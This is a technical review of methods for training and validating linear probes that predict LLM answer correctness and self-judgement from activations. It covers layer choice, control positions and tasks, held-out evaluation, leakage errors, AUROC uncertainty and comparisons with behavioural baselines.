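The best layers for probing correctness are usually in the middle of the model or later. Kumaran and colleagues report layer 30 of 62 for Gemma and layer 20 of 28 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Within that range, the exact layer often makes little difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared three late layers in each of two models. The probes' average AUROC ranged from 0.819 to 0.838 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.794 to 0.796 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

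Researchers often run a probe at every layer and plot the scores. The plot can show where a signal becomes decodable, but the first layer that beats chance may do so by luck. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) probed the last prompt token at 21 depths, from 0% to 100% of the model, to predict whether the model's sampled answers would be inconsistent with each other. If the 21 tests were independent and each had a 5% false-positive rate, about two sweeps in three would contain at least one false positive. The study therefore required two consecutive depths to beat chance before counting a signal as present. This rule is sensible, but neighbouring layers share most of their content, so it helps less than it would with independent tests. The researchers also chose the rule only after seeing the results of a coarser sweep.

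Papers number layers differently. In the arithmetic study by Goel and colleagues, layer 0 is the token's vector before any processing. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* uses layer 0 for the output of the first layer, after attention has brought in information from other tokens. A probe on a fixed token must therefore perform at chance at layer 0 under the first convention, but can do better under the second.

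Reporting the best layer from a sweep also inflates the score unless separate data decided which layer to use.

### The verify-then-correct experiment

Kumaran and colleagues compared token positions on their 7,227 TriviaQA questions. Gemma answered each question, judged its own answer and then gave a second one. They recorded activations during the verification step at four positions: the third question token, the last answer token, the post-answer newline and the last prompt token.

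They trained linear probes to predict the model's self-judgement, whether it would change its answer, and whether the second answer would be right. They compared the probes with a logistic regression on behavioural measures, which come from the model's outputs rather than its activations. For self-judgement, the measures were average token log-probability, verbal confidence and, where it varied, the correctness of the first answer. For the other two targets, the measures were log-probability, verbal confidence and the logit margin between Y and N.

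The paper's appendix separates the probe's own score from the score of a regression that combines it with the behavioural measures. These are the AUROCs for the newline at layer 30:

| Target | Answers | Behavioural measures | Probe alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judgement, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Self-judgement, wrong answers | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 | 0.948 |
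| Answer change, wrong answers | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 | 0.931 |
| Successful correction, wrong answers | 1,764 | 0.724 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Successful correction, wrong answers that changed | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 | 0.605 |

For self-judgement on wrong answers, the paper also reports an AUROC of 0.892, beside a plot of the probe's scores. Both 0.892 and 0.958 are for the probe alone, while combining it with the behavioural measures gives 0.948. The paper does not explain why the two probe scores differ. One probe may have been trained only on wrong answers and the other on all answers. Both scores are far above the 0.715 for behavioural measures.

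The self-judgement scores show that most of the information needed to predict Gemma's verdict is already present at the newline, before the prompt asks for one. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the logit margin between Y and N but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right, so it predicts the verdict much better than it predicts correctness.

The probe has only a small advantage in predicting answer change, because the logit margin alone reaches 0.907. Its advantage is much larger among the wrong answers that Gemma had just endorsed, where the behavioural measures barely predicted which answers Gemma would still change (0.556), while the newline probe reached 0.867. A probe at the last answer token improved on the behavioural measures by 0.239, compared with 0.311 for the newline probe. A probe at the third question token did not improve on them.

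The last two rows of the table show why the choice of cases matters for correction. A wrong answer has to change to become right, so across all wrong answers, anything that predicts a change also helps to predict success. Among the 856 wrong answers that changed, predicting a change no longer helps, and the behavioural measures no longer predict success. With that many cases, an uninformative measure would usually score between about 0.46 and 0.54, so 0.475 is indistinguishable from chance, while 0.614 is well above it.

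Two details make the correction result less impressive. The logit margin, the best single measure, reached 0.531 on the same cases, so the probe's lead over it is about 0.08, compared with 0.14 over the combined baseline. A classifier that used only word frequencies and the lengths of the question and answer predicted whether second answers were right with an AUROC of 0.585. The paper describes this as near chance and reports that these features added nothing to the behavioural measures. It does not state which answers the 0.585 covers, but if they are the same 856, the probe's lead over this classifier is only about 0.03.

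Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern on 3,500 questions. Its newline probe predicted self-judgement with an AUROC of 0.961 overall and 0.917 on wrong answers, where the behavioural measures reached 0.646. For successful correction, the main text compares a probe score of 0.774 with a baseline of 0.568. However, the appendix shows that the 0.774 covers all 1,245 wrong answers in that analysis, for which the behavioural measures reached 0.719. The fair comparison with Gemma's 856 uses only the 741 answers that changed. On those, the probe reached 0.679 and the behavioural measures 0.575, so the probe's advantage in Qwen is about 0.10, not the 0.21 implied by the main text.

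Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma on MNLI, a dataset in which the model labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or being neutral towards it. They used the 3,395 neutral cases, because Gemma rarely revised its answer in the others. The newline probe predicted self-judgement with an AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.534 for verbal confidence. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the correction succeeded with an AUROC of 0.862, while the behavioural measures stayed near chance at 0.512. The result is much stronger than on trivia, but correction is easier here because rejecting one of the three labels leaves only two. About nine in ten of these corrections succeeded, so the score depends on roughly 70 failures.

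### What the third question token can rule out

The third question token is the experiment's control position. A probe there predicted self-judgement on MNLI with an AUROC of 0.503, which is about chance, and had no predictive power on trivia. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* uses the same control.

This result makes some faults in the analysis less likely. For example, if the researchers had accidentally included the verdict among the probe's inputs, even a probe on an irrelevant token would have scored above chance. The newline probe used the same code, so its score probably does not come from such a fault.

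Even as a check for faults, the control can miss questions that appear in both the training and test data. A probe at the newline could recognise such a question, but a probe at the third token usually could not. For example, if two questions both begin "What is the", the prompts are identical up to that point, so the activations at the third token are identical at every layer and no probe there can separate the questions.

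The control also cannot rule out question difficulty as an explanation, because the third token comes before the words that make a question hard. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of Palau?" are identical up to "the", although one may be much harder for a model. Whether a newline probe detected only difficulty or a real evaluation of the answer, it would score well at the newline and at chance at the third question token.

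Kumaran and colleagues found some evidence that a question's difficulty affects the model's verdict on its answer. They replaced the answer's token vectors with averages and measured how well the model could still tell its right answers from its wrong ones, using a sensitivity score where zero means no ability. Gemma's score fell from 1.17 to 0.09, but Qwen's fell only from 1.44 to 0.83. They attribute Qwen's remaining ability to difficulty information in the question tokens. They also address difficulty with estimates from repeated sampling, but the third question token adds nothing to that argument.

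### Stronger control positions

The last question token is a better choice, because a probe there shows how much of the newline probe's score the question alone could provide. The verify-then-correct experiment did not include this token among its four positions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* probed a nearby position, the colon directly before the answer. That probe explained about 20% of the variance in Gemma's verbal confidence, compared with about 75% for a probe at the newline. Most of the information about verbal confidence found at the newline therefore appears only after the answer. The question alone might predict correctness better than it predicts verbal confidence, but this comparison did not test that.

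*Unsure but Certain* (2026) made a similar comparison for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes and in which each token can draw on the text before and after it. A question token in such a model can already reflect the answer, so the researchers also ran the model on the question alone. The AUROC was 0.647 for the question alone, 0.676 for the question tokens when the answer was present, and 0.720 for the answer tokens. The increase of 0.073 from the question alone to the answer tokens had a 95% interval from 0.032 to 0.115.

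The study concludes that this increase reflects the answer and not the difficulty of the input. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the answer tokens could also express difficulty in a form that is easier for a probe to read. A small increase is still informative, because it shows that a claim about the answer may have little evidence behind it. When Kirin added the activation at the end of the prompt to a set of difficulty measures, the activations from early in the response kept an advantage of only 0.056, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.128.

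The researcher can swap the answer while keeping the question and token position fixed, for example by replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" in the prompt and applying the probe at the newline again. Any information the probe gets from the question alone stays the same, so a change in its score must come from the answer.

Kumaran and colleagues had the material for this test. For 1,929 questions, they asked GPT-4o to write three wrong answers: a plausible one, an obviously wrong one on the same topic, and an unrelated one. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the obviously wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions, so its verdicts clearly depended on the answer. The newline probes predicted these verdicts with AUROCs from 0.981 to 0.995.

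Those AUROCs still compare answers to different questions, because the researchers scored each kind of wrong answer separately and each question appeared only once per score. The same problem affects the high scores for successful correction, which ranged from 0.813 to 0.859. Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly before it was given the substitute. Its success in replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" therefore depended mostly on whether it could already name the capital, and a probe that detected easy questions could predict that. A better test would measure how often the probe scores the right answer above a wrong one to the same question.

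One can also keep the answer and remove the question. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, did this for correctness probes on exact answer tokens in 12 models. They first stopped later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". The probe's prediction flipped for some answers and hardly changed for others. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had little effect. They then ran the models on the answers alone, and most of the predictions that had hardly changed in the first test hardly changed in this one either.

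For this second group, the probe cannot be comparing the answer with the question. It may be using features of the answer itself, such as an obscure name. This would fit with another result: these answers tended to concern less popular subjects and to be wrong more often. The division into two groups is less certain than the effect, because a prediction close to the cut-off flips more easily than a confident one. Still, the test takes little compute and can reveal reliance on the answer alone, which a control at the question cannot.

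Neighbouring tokens are useful mainly for locating a signal. A token before the answer can serve as a control position, where the signal should be absent, but a token after the newline cannot, because it can draw on the newline's activation. Gemma's self-judgement was still decodable 6, 12 and 18 tokens after the newline. A token inside the reasoning would also have been a poor control in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* found that information about confidence built up over the model's reasoning and peaked at its last token, where it was about as strong as at the newline.

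A probe on the vector before the first layer must score exactly 0.5 at the newline, as in the study by Goel and colleagues. Any other score means that the code selected the wrong token or layer. At the last answer token, this vector identifies only the token, so a probe measures how well that token alone predicts the label. This score is a baseline for later layers at the same position.

### When position itself predicts the label

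A probe that reads every token of a long response can use token position as a shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas faced this problem on 25 reasoning tasks. They had each model solve a question step by step, then copied the activation at one token of its reasoning into a prompt that asked for the answer directly. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They used a linear probe to predict this label from the activation.

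Earlier tokens recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore estimate a token's position in the reasoning and predict the usual success rate there, without using any information specific to the question. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured this with two control tasks, training the same kind of probe on altered labels.

Suppose there are four questions, A to D, and two positions, with 1 for recovering and 0 for failed:

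| Labels for A, B, C, D | Token 10 | Token 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Origin control | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Within-position control | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

The origin control gives every activation at a position the same random label. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the questions at each position. Token 10 keeps its success rate of 75% and token 200 keeps its rate of 25%, but which questions succeed is now random. A probe can beat chance on these shuffled labels only by predicting each position's success rate.

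Selectivity is the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's. The averages over the 25 tasks were as follows:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The within-position control is more relevant because it preserves the shortcut in the real labels. Differences in success rate between positions raised the control probes' AUROC only slightly above chance, so these differences explain little of the real probes' performance. Within-position selectivity was positive for every task in both models, but it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about judging causes.

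This control does not rule out a probe that relies only on question difficulty. Shuffling labels between questions breaks the link between label and difficulty, while the real labels keep it. In the example, A is the easiest question and D the hardest. A probe that scored questions only by difficulty, with B and C tied in the middle, would reach an AUROC of 0.875 on the real labels and, on average, no better than chance on the shuffled ones. Its selectivity would be high even though it could not distinguish one token of a question's reasoning from another.

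Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all activations from a question in the same part of the data, so the probe could not memorise individual questions, but it could still learn what easy questions have in common. Comparing recovering and failed activations within the same question would remove that possibility. This is feasible with their data because about 96% of questions for Llama and 97% for Qwen had at least one of each. The comparison would have to account for position, because recovering activations tend to come earlier in the reasoning for a question.

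## Fitting the probe and testing it on held-out data

Once the labels, token and range of layers are chosen, fitting a linear probe takes little computation. Getting a trustworthy score is harder because a probe has so many weights. It has one for each number in the activation, which makes 5,376 for Gemma 3 27B, while Kumaran and colleagues had only 856 changed wrong answers on which to predict correctability. With more weights than cases, a linear probe can nearly always separate its training cases perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its score on new cases shows whether it can predict the labels.

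### The procedure

The following steps come mostly from Mehrafarin and Konstas. The last comes from Kirin's study of correctness in the Ouro models.

1. Split the questions into five groups, called folds. Each fold serves once as the test set for a probe trained on the other four. All activations from one question go into the same fold, because they resemble each other and the probe could otherwise score well by recognising questions from training.

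2. Standardise every coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this, the penalty in the next step would favour the few coordinates that vary most. Both numbers must come from the training folds alone, so that the test cases have no influence on the probe.

3. Find the weights w and bias b that minimise

   −(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (α/2)‖w‖²

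   where y is 1 or 0 for each of the n training cases and p is the probe's probability. The first part grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The second, the L2 penalty, adds up the squared weights and so discourages the large weights that a probe needs to fit chance patterns. If one class is rare, the researcher can drop cases of the other at random until the training set is balanced, but the test set keeps its natural proportions.

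4. Choose the penalty strength α inside the training folds. Mehrafarin and Konstas tried eight values from 0.0001 to 1,000, each time training on three of the four folds and scoring the fourth. They then refitted the probe on all four with the best value. A researcher who wants to report the best layer should choose it the same way, or the choice will favour a layer that happens to suit the test cases.

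5. Score the test fold with the finished probe, repeat for the other folds, and compute the AUROC from all the held-out scores.

6. Draw whole questions at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and recompute the AUROC. Kirin repeated this 10,000 times in some analyses. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. This procedure, the bootstrap, has to resample questions because answers to the same question are not independent. If four answers to each of 170 questions always received the same label and score, the 680 answers would be worth only 170, and an interval that treated them as separate would be half as wide as it should be.

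A simpler alternative to the third step is to set w to the difference of class means, which is the average activation for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. This method has no penalty to tune, but unlike logistic regression, it can't account for how the coordinates vary together.

Another way to limit the probe is to give it fewer inputs. Kirin combined activations from several layers into a list of 24,576 numbers, then compressed them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. In the main pre-answer test, the probe received only 16 components. Like standardising, this compression should be fitted on the training cases alone, because it can otherwise use information from the test cases.

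### Two errors that inflated a result

The first rule is easy to break by accident when several rows of data come from one source. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrects an earlier version of the paper that broke it. The study tested whether a linear probe could identify which of two replies to the same request a person had preferred.

The first version made two rows from each pair of replies: the difference between their activations, and that difference with its signs reversed. It then split the rows at random into training and test sets, so the training set might contain (2, −1) with the label "first reply preferred" while the test set contained (−2, 1) with the opposite label. The probe had no bias term, so reversing the signs of its input reversed the sign of its score, and any probe that had fitted the first row also got the second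 right. Its accuracy was 84.5%. Accuracy was 61.5% when Kirin kept both rows from each pair on the same side of the split and used a larger set of pairs.

A second linear probe scored each reply separately, and the leak lowered its accuracy to 21.75%, far below chance. About 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. The two replies in a pair follow the same conversation but have opposite labels, so a probe that relied on features of the conversation tended to give the test reply its partner's label. The first version presented this low score as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. With a clean split, the probe labelled 54.9% of replies correctly. A correctness probe could have the same problem if a question's right and wrong answers are split between the training and test sets.

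Splitting by identifier keeps training and test items separate only if the identifiers are reliable. In the correctness study, Kirin found 195 mathematics items whose identifiers repeated across subjects, which put them on both sides of the split. A probe used to pick the best of several candidate answers had an accuracy of 0.669 on that split and 0.627 on a split without those items.

The other error in the preference study involved the order of the replies, and it affected a nonlinear network with 4.7 million parameters, not a linear probe. The network took both replies as input and gave a positive score if it picked the first. Kirin had trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. Its accuracy on 8,552 pairs was 94.9% in that test, but 19.2% when the preferred reply came second. In about three quarters of the pairs, it picked whichever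 reply came first.

Suppose the network scores a pair at +1.0 with the preferred reply first and +1.5 with the rejected reply first, where a positive score favours whichever reply comes first. The fixed-order test counts this pair as correct. But the part of the score that depends on content is (1.0 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25, which favours the rejected reply, so the pair counts as wrong when both orders are used. Scored this way, the network's accuracy was 64.7%.

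The first version included a check for order effects. It swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. This check could not reveal the problem because adding a constant to every score does not change the correlation.

A linear probe on the difference between two activations can favour a position only if it has a bias term. A probe applied to a prompt that lists two candidate answers can also favour a position. If the right answer always comes first in the test, either probe could score well just by favouring the first position.

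Mistakes in preparing the data can also hide a signal. Kirin's second version kept only the first 384 tokens of long conversations, which removed the final replies from many of them and made the two inputs identical in 615 of 8,000 test pairs. These pairs counted as errors, as did 34 whose texts were the same to begin with, and the linear probe scored 56.5% on features from all four passes through the model's layers. With the ends of the conversations kept and ties counted as half right, the probe scored 60.6%.

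### Control tasks and other null tests

A good score on a clean held-out set shows that the probe works on new cases, but it may still do so by recognising something, such as a word, and recalling the label it memorised. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this memorisation. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, using the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag in every training and test sentence. If "dog" was given the adverb tag, for example, it was always labelled an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

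Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity with accuracy instead of AUROC:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The MLP learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task are weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify.

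In a control task for a correctness probe, the random labels must belong to something that recurs across training and test data, such as the last word of the answer, or token position, which Mehrafarin and Konstas used in their controls. The part-of-speech control works because the same words occur in both sets. If a researcher gave each question a random label and then split the data by question, no test question would have appeared in training, and every probe would score at chance however much it had memorised.

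Researchers use three other null tests, and they answer different questions:

| Test | What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | Gives random labels to a recurring feature | How well could the probe do by memorising that feature? |
| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the real labels at random | Could the whole procedure produce this score by chance? |
| Random direction | Replaces the fitted weights with random ones | Would almost any direction separate the cases? |
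| Untrained model | Replaces the model's own weights with random ones | Does the signal depend on what the model learned in training? |

Shuffling the labels is a useful control only if it is repeated many times. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) trained a linear probe to detect whether someone had altered a model's activations. It was 95.8% accurate in one model and 75.0% in another, and none of 200 refits with shuffled labels reached those values. In the Ouro correctness study, Kirin tested a probe that picked the best of several candidate answers, and ran only one shuffled fit at each of four places in the model. Chance was 0.282, but the shuffled fits scored between 0.331 and 0.421. At one of these places, the real probe scored 0.40 and the shuffled one 0.347, so the shuffled probe had more than half of the real probe's advantage over chance. This is possibly because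 weights fitted to noise still apply the same direction to every test case. If that direction lines up with a strong cue, the probe does better on many cases at once, and one shuffled fit cannot show how often that happens.

None of these tests rules out a cue that correlates with the labels but is not what the researcher wanted to measure. Suppose wrong answers tend to be longer and the probe reads only length. As with question difficulty, shuffling the labels would break their link with length, so the real probe would look good by comparison. Random labels for last words do not involve length, and a random direction will rarely track length as well as the fitted one. An untrained model may show that length can be read from the tokens alone, but it would not help detect a cue that only a trained model computes, such as how obscure a question is.

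### How certain is an AUROC of 0.614?

The correctability score on the 856 changed answers is a good example, because it is low enough for chance to matter. About a third of the second answers were right, which gives roughly n₁ = 285 positive and n₀ = 571 negative cases. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the standard error of an AUROC A from these numbers:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

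Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two positive cases both outrank the same negative one. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one positive case outranks two negatives. For A = 0.614, Q₁ is 0.443, Q₂ is 0.467 and A² is 0.377. The three terms in the brackets are then 0.24, 18.75 and 51.39, which add up to about 70.4. Dividing this sum by 285 × 571 = 162,735 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.021, and a 95% interval from 0.573 to 0.655.

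The probe's AUROC of 0.614 is more than five standard errors above chance. The paper also uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the probe's score improves on the behavioural measures. That result is weaker, with a χ² of 9.5, which corresponds to about three standard errors. The interval for the probe's AUROC also includes 0.585, the AUROC of the classifier based on word frequencies and lengths, though a fair comparison would score both on the same resampled questions.

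The formula applies to a probe chosen in advance, not to the best probe from a sweep of Gemma's 62 layers. If no layer held any information and the 62 results were independent, the best one would score about 0.55 on average, not 0.5. That is well below 0.614, so picking the best layer cannot explain the whole result.

Choosing the best of several layers could explain part of the result. If ten layers all had a true AUROC of 0.59 and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 0.62. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller. Kumaran and colleagues also report layer 30 for all their Gemma targets, which makes it less likely that they chose it to suit this one. When a study reports the best layer from a sweep, its score should be compared with the best-layer scores from many repeats of the same sweep with shuffled labels.

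The formula also misses the uncertainty that comes from how questions are assigned to folds. When Kirin tried 31 arrangements of the folds, the gain from adding activations to one baseline ranged from 0.038 to 0.056, and its interval excluded zero in only 22 of them. The fitting software can also affect the results. A reviewer of the preference study found that three of the four probe fits had stopped before converging, so the results depended on the number of processor threads.

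### What the weights can show

A fitted probe has one weight for each coordinate. Because a classifier also uses its weights to cancel noise, the largest weights are not a reliable guide to where the model represents correctness. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) explain this problem in their work on decoding brain activity, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

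A probe can give a large weight to a coordinate that holds no information about correctness. For example, activations might have two coordinates. The first is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus some disturbance unrelated to correctness. The second is the disturbance alone. A right answer with a disturbance of 5 gives (6, 5), and a wrong answer with a disturbance of 8 gives (8, 8). The first coordinate alone ranks the wrong answer higher. The weights (1, −1) cancel the disturbance, giving the right answer a score of 1 and the wrong answer a score of 0. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the general point that the disturbance largely determines the direction of the weights.

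Haufe and colleagues recover how the activations differ by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how the coordinates vary together. The result, called the activation pattern, points along (1, 0) in the example, so its second coordinate is zero. The difference of class means points the same way. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) therefore recommends the difference of means for specifying a concept, while a linear probe gives the direction from which the concept is easiest to read.

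In practice, the weights and the pattern point in very different directions. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Across 150 probes, Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine between weights and pattern of 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the difference of means had a median cosine of 0.99. The weights were also less stable than the pattern. Each probe had five versions, one per test fold, and any two versions shared three of their four training folds. The least similar pair typically had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the pattern.

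Kumaran and colleagues compared the weights of their self-judgement probe at layer 30 of Gemma with those of a probe for P(IK), which they estimated as the share of 20 sampled answers that were right. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was 0.007. They conclude that the error-detection signal is independent of what the model knows about the question, and so is not a proxy for question difficulty.

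A cosine near zero is unremarkable with so many coordinates. For two random vectors in d dimensions, the cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 5,376 dimensions that is 0.0136, so about 95% of random pairs fall between −0.027 and 0.027. A weight vector that is mostly noise will be nearly perpendicular to almost any other vector. Kirin warns that a poorly estimated probe can have a low cosine with a good one even when both read the same signal. Probes trained on the first and last of Ouro's four passes through layer 8 had a cosine of 0.27, but the last-pass probe, when applied to the first pass, was only about 0.05 less accurate than the probe trained on that pass.

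Two probes with perpendicular weights can still produce correlated scores. If two activation coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 across questions, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second have weights with a cosine of zero, but their scores have a correlation of 0.9.

In a similar case from Kumaran and colleagues' own results, a self-judgement probe trained on MNLI predicted Gemma's verdicts on trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.934, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on trivia. The cosine between the two sets of weights was 0.132. Although that is well above the random range, one could not infer from it that the MNLI probe would predict the trivia verdicts nearly as well as the trivia probe.

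The value of 0.007 therefore does not show that the two signals are independent. The self-judgement probe's score has a correlation of 0.46 with whether the answer is right, and P(IK) estimates how often the model gets that same question right, so the two probes' scores are very likely correlated. Computing that correlation on held-out questions would settle the matter. Kumaran and colleagues put P(IK) into a regression alongside the self-judgement probe's score, which is a better test of their claim than the angle between the weights.

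## Comparing the probe with the text and the model's outputs

A probe can pass every check on held-out data and still add nothing to a simpler measure, such as the length of the answer. Researchers test whether activations contribute anything by comparing the probe with predictors that don't use them.

### From answer length to repeated samples

| Baseline | What it needs | What it can pick up |
|---|---|---|
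| Length and format | The answer | Rambling, fragments, a missing final line |
| Word statistics | The text and labelled examples | Words that are common in wrong answers |
| Separate text encoder | The text and a second model | Meaning and plausibility |
| Token log-probability | The model's output probabilities | How predictable the wording was |
| Verbal confidence | Another prompt to the model | The confidence the model states |
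| Logit margin | Another prompt and the logits of the reply | How strongly the model favours Yes over No |
| Agreement among samples | Several more complete answers | Whether the model keeps giving the same answer |

The order is approximate. For instance, anyone with a chat window can ask a model how sure it is, but not everyone can see its log-probabilities.

Response length is the easiest property of the text to check. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), length alone predicted which responses were hallucinated with an AUROC of 0.664, while a probe on a second model's activations reached 0.894. When the researchers sorted the responses by length and compared each only with others in the same tenth, the probe still reached 0.881, so length explains little of its score.

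Word statistics can reveal a faulty dataset. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on Llama 3.3 70B. On HaluEval, a popular dataset of correct and hallucinated answers, a control that used only the word frequencies of the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. A linear probe on differences between layers reached 0.96, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own responses. The control requires the reference answer, so it can't be used as a detector, but it measures how well wording alone separates correct answers from hallucinated ones.

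When a text baseline does badly, the classifier may be at fault and not the text. Kirin trained three text classifiers on the same 48 opening tokens of each logic solution that gave the probe an AUROC of 0.758. One based on word frequencies reached 0.641, and a fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 0.552. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, an older type of language model, reached 0.770. Had Kirin stopped after the first two, the probe would have seemed to read something absent from the text. (The DeBERTa score is the one that collapsed after Kirin's small relabelling.)

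A sentence encoder, which compresses a whole text into one vector, can be a particularly weak control. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.47 to 0.55 for such encoders on HaluBench, where the task is to detect answers that a passage does not support. The paper attributes this to one vector being too coarse to compare an answer with a passage.

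Hussain and Kantarcioglu also used HaluBench, where average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.56, P(True) 0.60, and a method that looks for contradictions among ten samples 0.54. A linear probe on the last token reached 0.91. A logistic regression on several statistics of the log-probabilities, such as their minimum and variance, reached 0.76. This regression is a fairer comparison for the probe than the plain average, because it also learned from labelled answers. The word-frequency control reached 0.77, which suggests that wording partly predicts the label here too. On RAGTruth, where experts marked unsupported claims in generated text, the same probe scored 0.46, no better than chance.

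Agreement among sampled answers is the baseline that requires the most computation, and it can be hard to improve on. Kirin tested whether the early probe helped decide when to withhold an answer. Once the model had completed several answers to the same question, adding the probe to a baseline that included their agreement gave no measurable improvement. A probe may still be worth using because it needs only one run of the model.

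### Beating a baseline and adding to it

Researchers can compare a probe's score with the baseline's, or they can add the probe to the baseline and measure the improvement. These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose a baseline and two probes each score four answers:

| Answer | Baseline | Probe P | Probe Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B (right) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C (wrong) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
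| D (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Probe P, probe Q and the baseline each have an AUROC of 0.75, so neither probe beats the baseline. Adding P's scores to the baseline's leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding Q's scores instead gives both right answers a score of 4 and both wrong answers a score of 2, which raises the AUROC to 1. Q therefore adds information that the baseline lacks, although its separate AUROC is the same as P's.

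Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran this test on two cybersecurity tasks. One was multiple choice. The other was a recall task, in which a model had to name the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its description. A response to the recall task counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that does not exist.

They grouped the available information into five blocks: the answer itself, its format, its text, the output probabilities together with agreement among samples, and the prompt. They fitted a classifier to each block and trained a final classifier to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a linear probe, and retrained the final classifier.

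| Model and task | Five blocks | Probe alone | All six | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains have 95% intervals above zero. On recall, Qwen's probe would look excellent by itself, but it adds almost nothing to the baseline. The baseline was already so close to 1 that no probe could have added more than 0.0111. A classifier that saw only the identifiers reached 0.9826, possibly by memorising invented ones that recur across prompts. On multiple choice, Qwen's probe alone beat the baseline by only 0.009, but adding the probe to the baseline raised the baseline's score by 0.029.

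The probe's gain over a baseline also depends on what the baseline leaves out. When Li and colleagues removed the output probabilities and sample agreement from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, the baseline's AUROC fell to 0.568. The probe's gain rose from 0.029 to 0.257, although the combined detector became worse. Llama's original baseline included the text of the chosen option but not its explanation, which was typically several hundred characters long. Including the full response cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

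The combined classifier must also be able to use the baseline surface features. In earlier versions of the logic study, Kirin compressed thousands of activation values together with a handful of surface features. In one dataset, the surface features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so they had almost no influence. On 680 questions, the surface features scored 0.652, the activations 0.763 and the combination also 0.763. The reported gain of 0.111 was therefore only the difference between the two separate scores. Kirin later compressed only the activations, then added the surface features.

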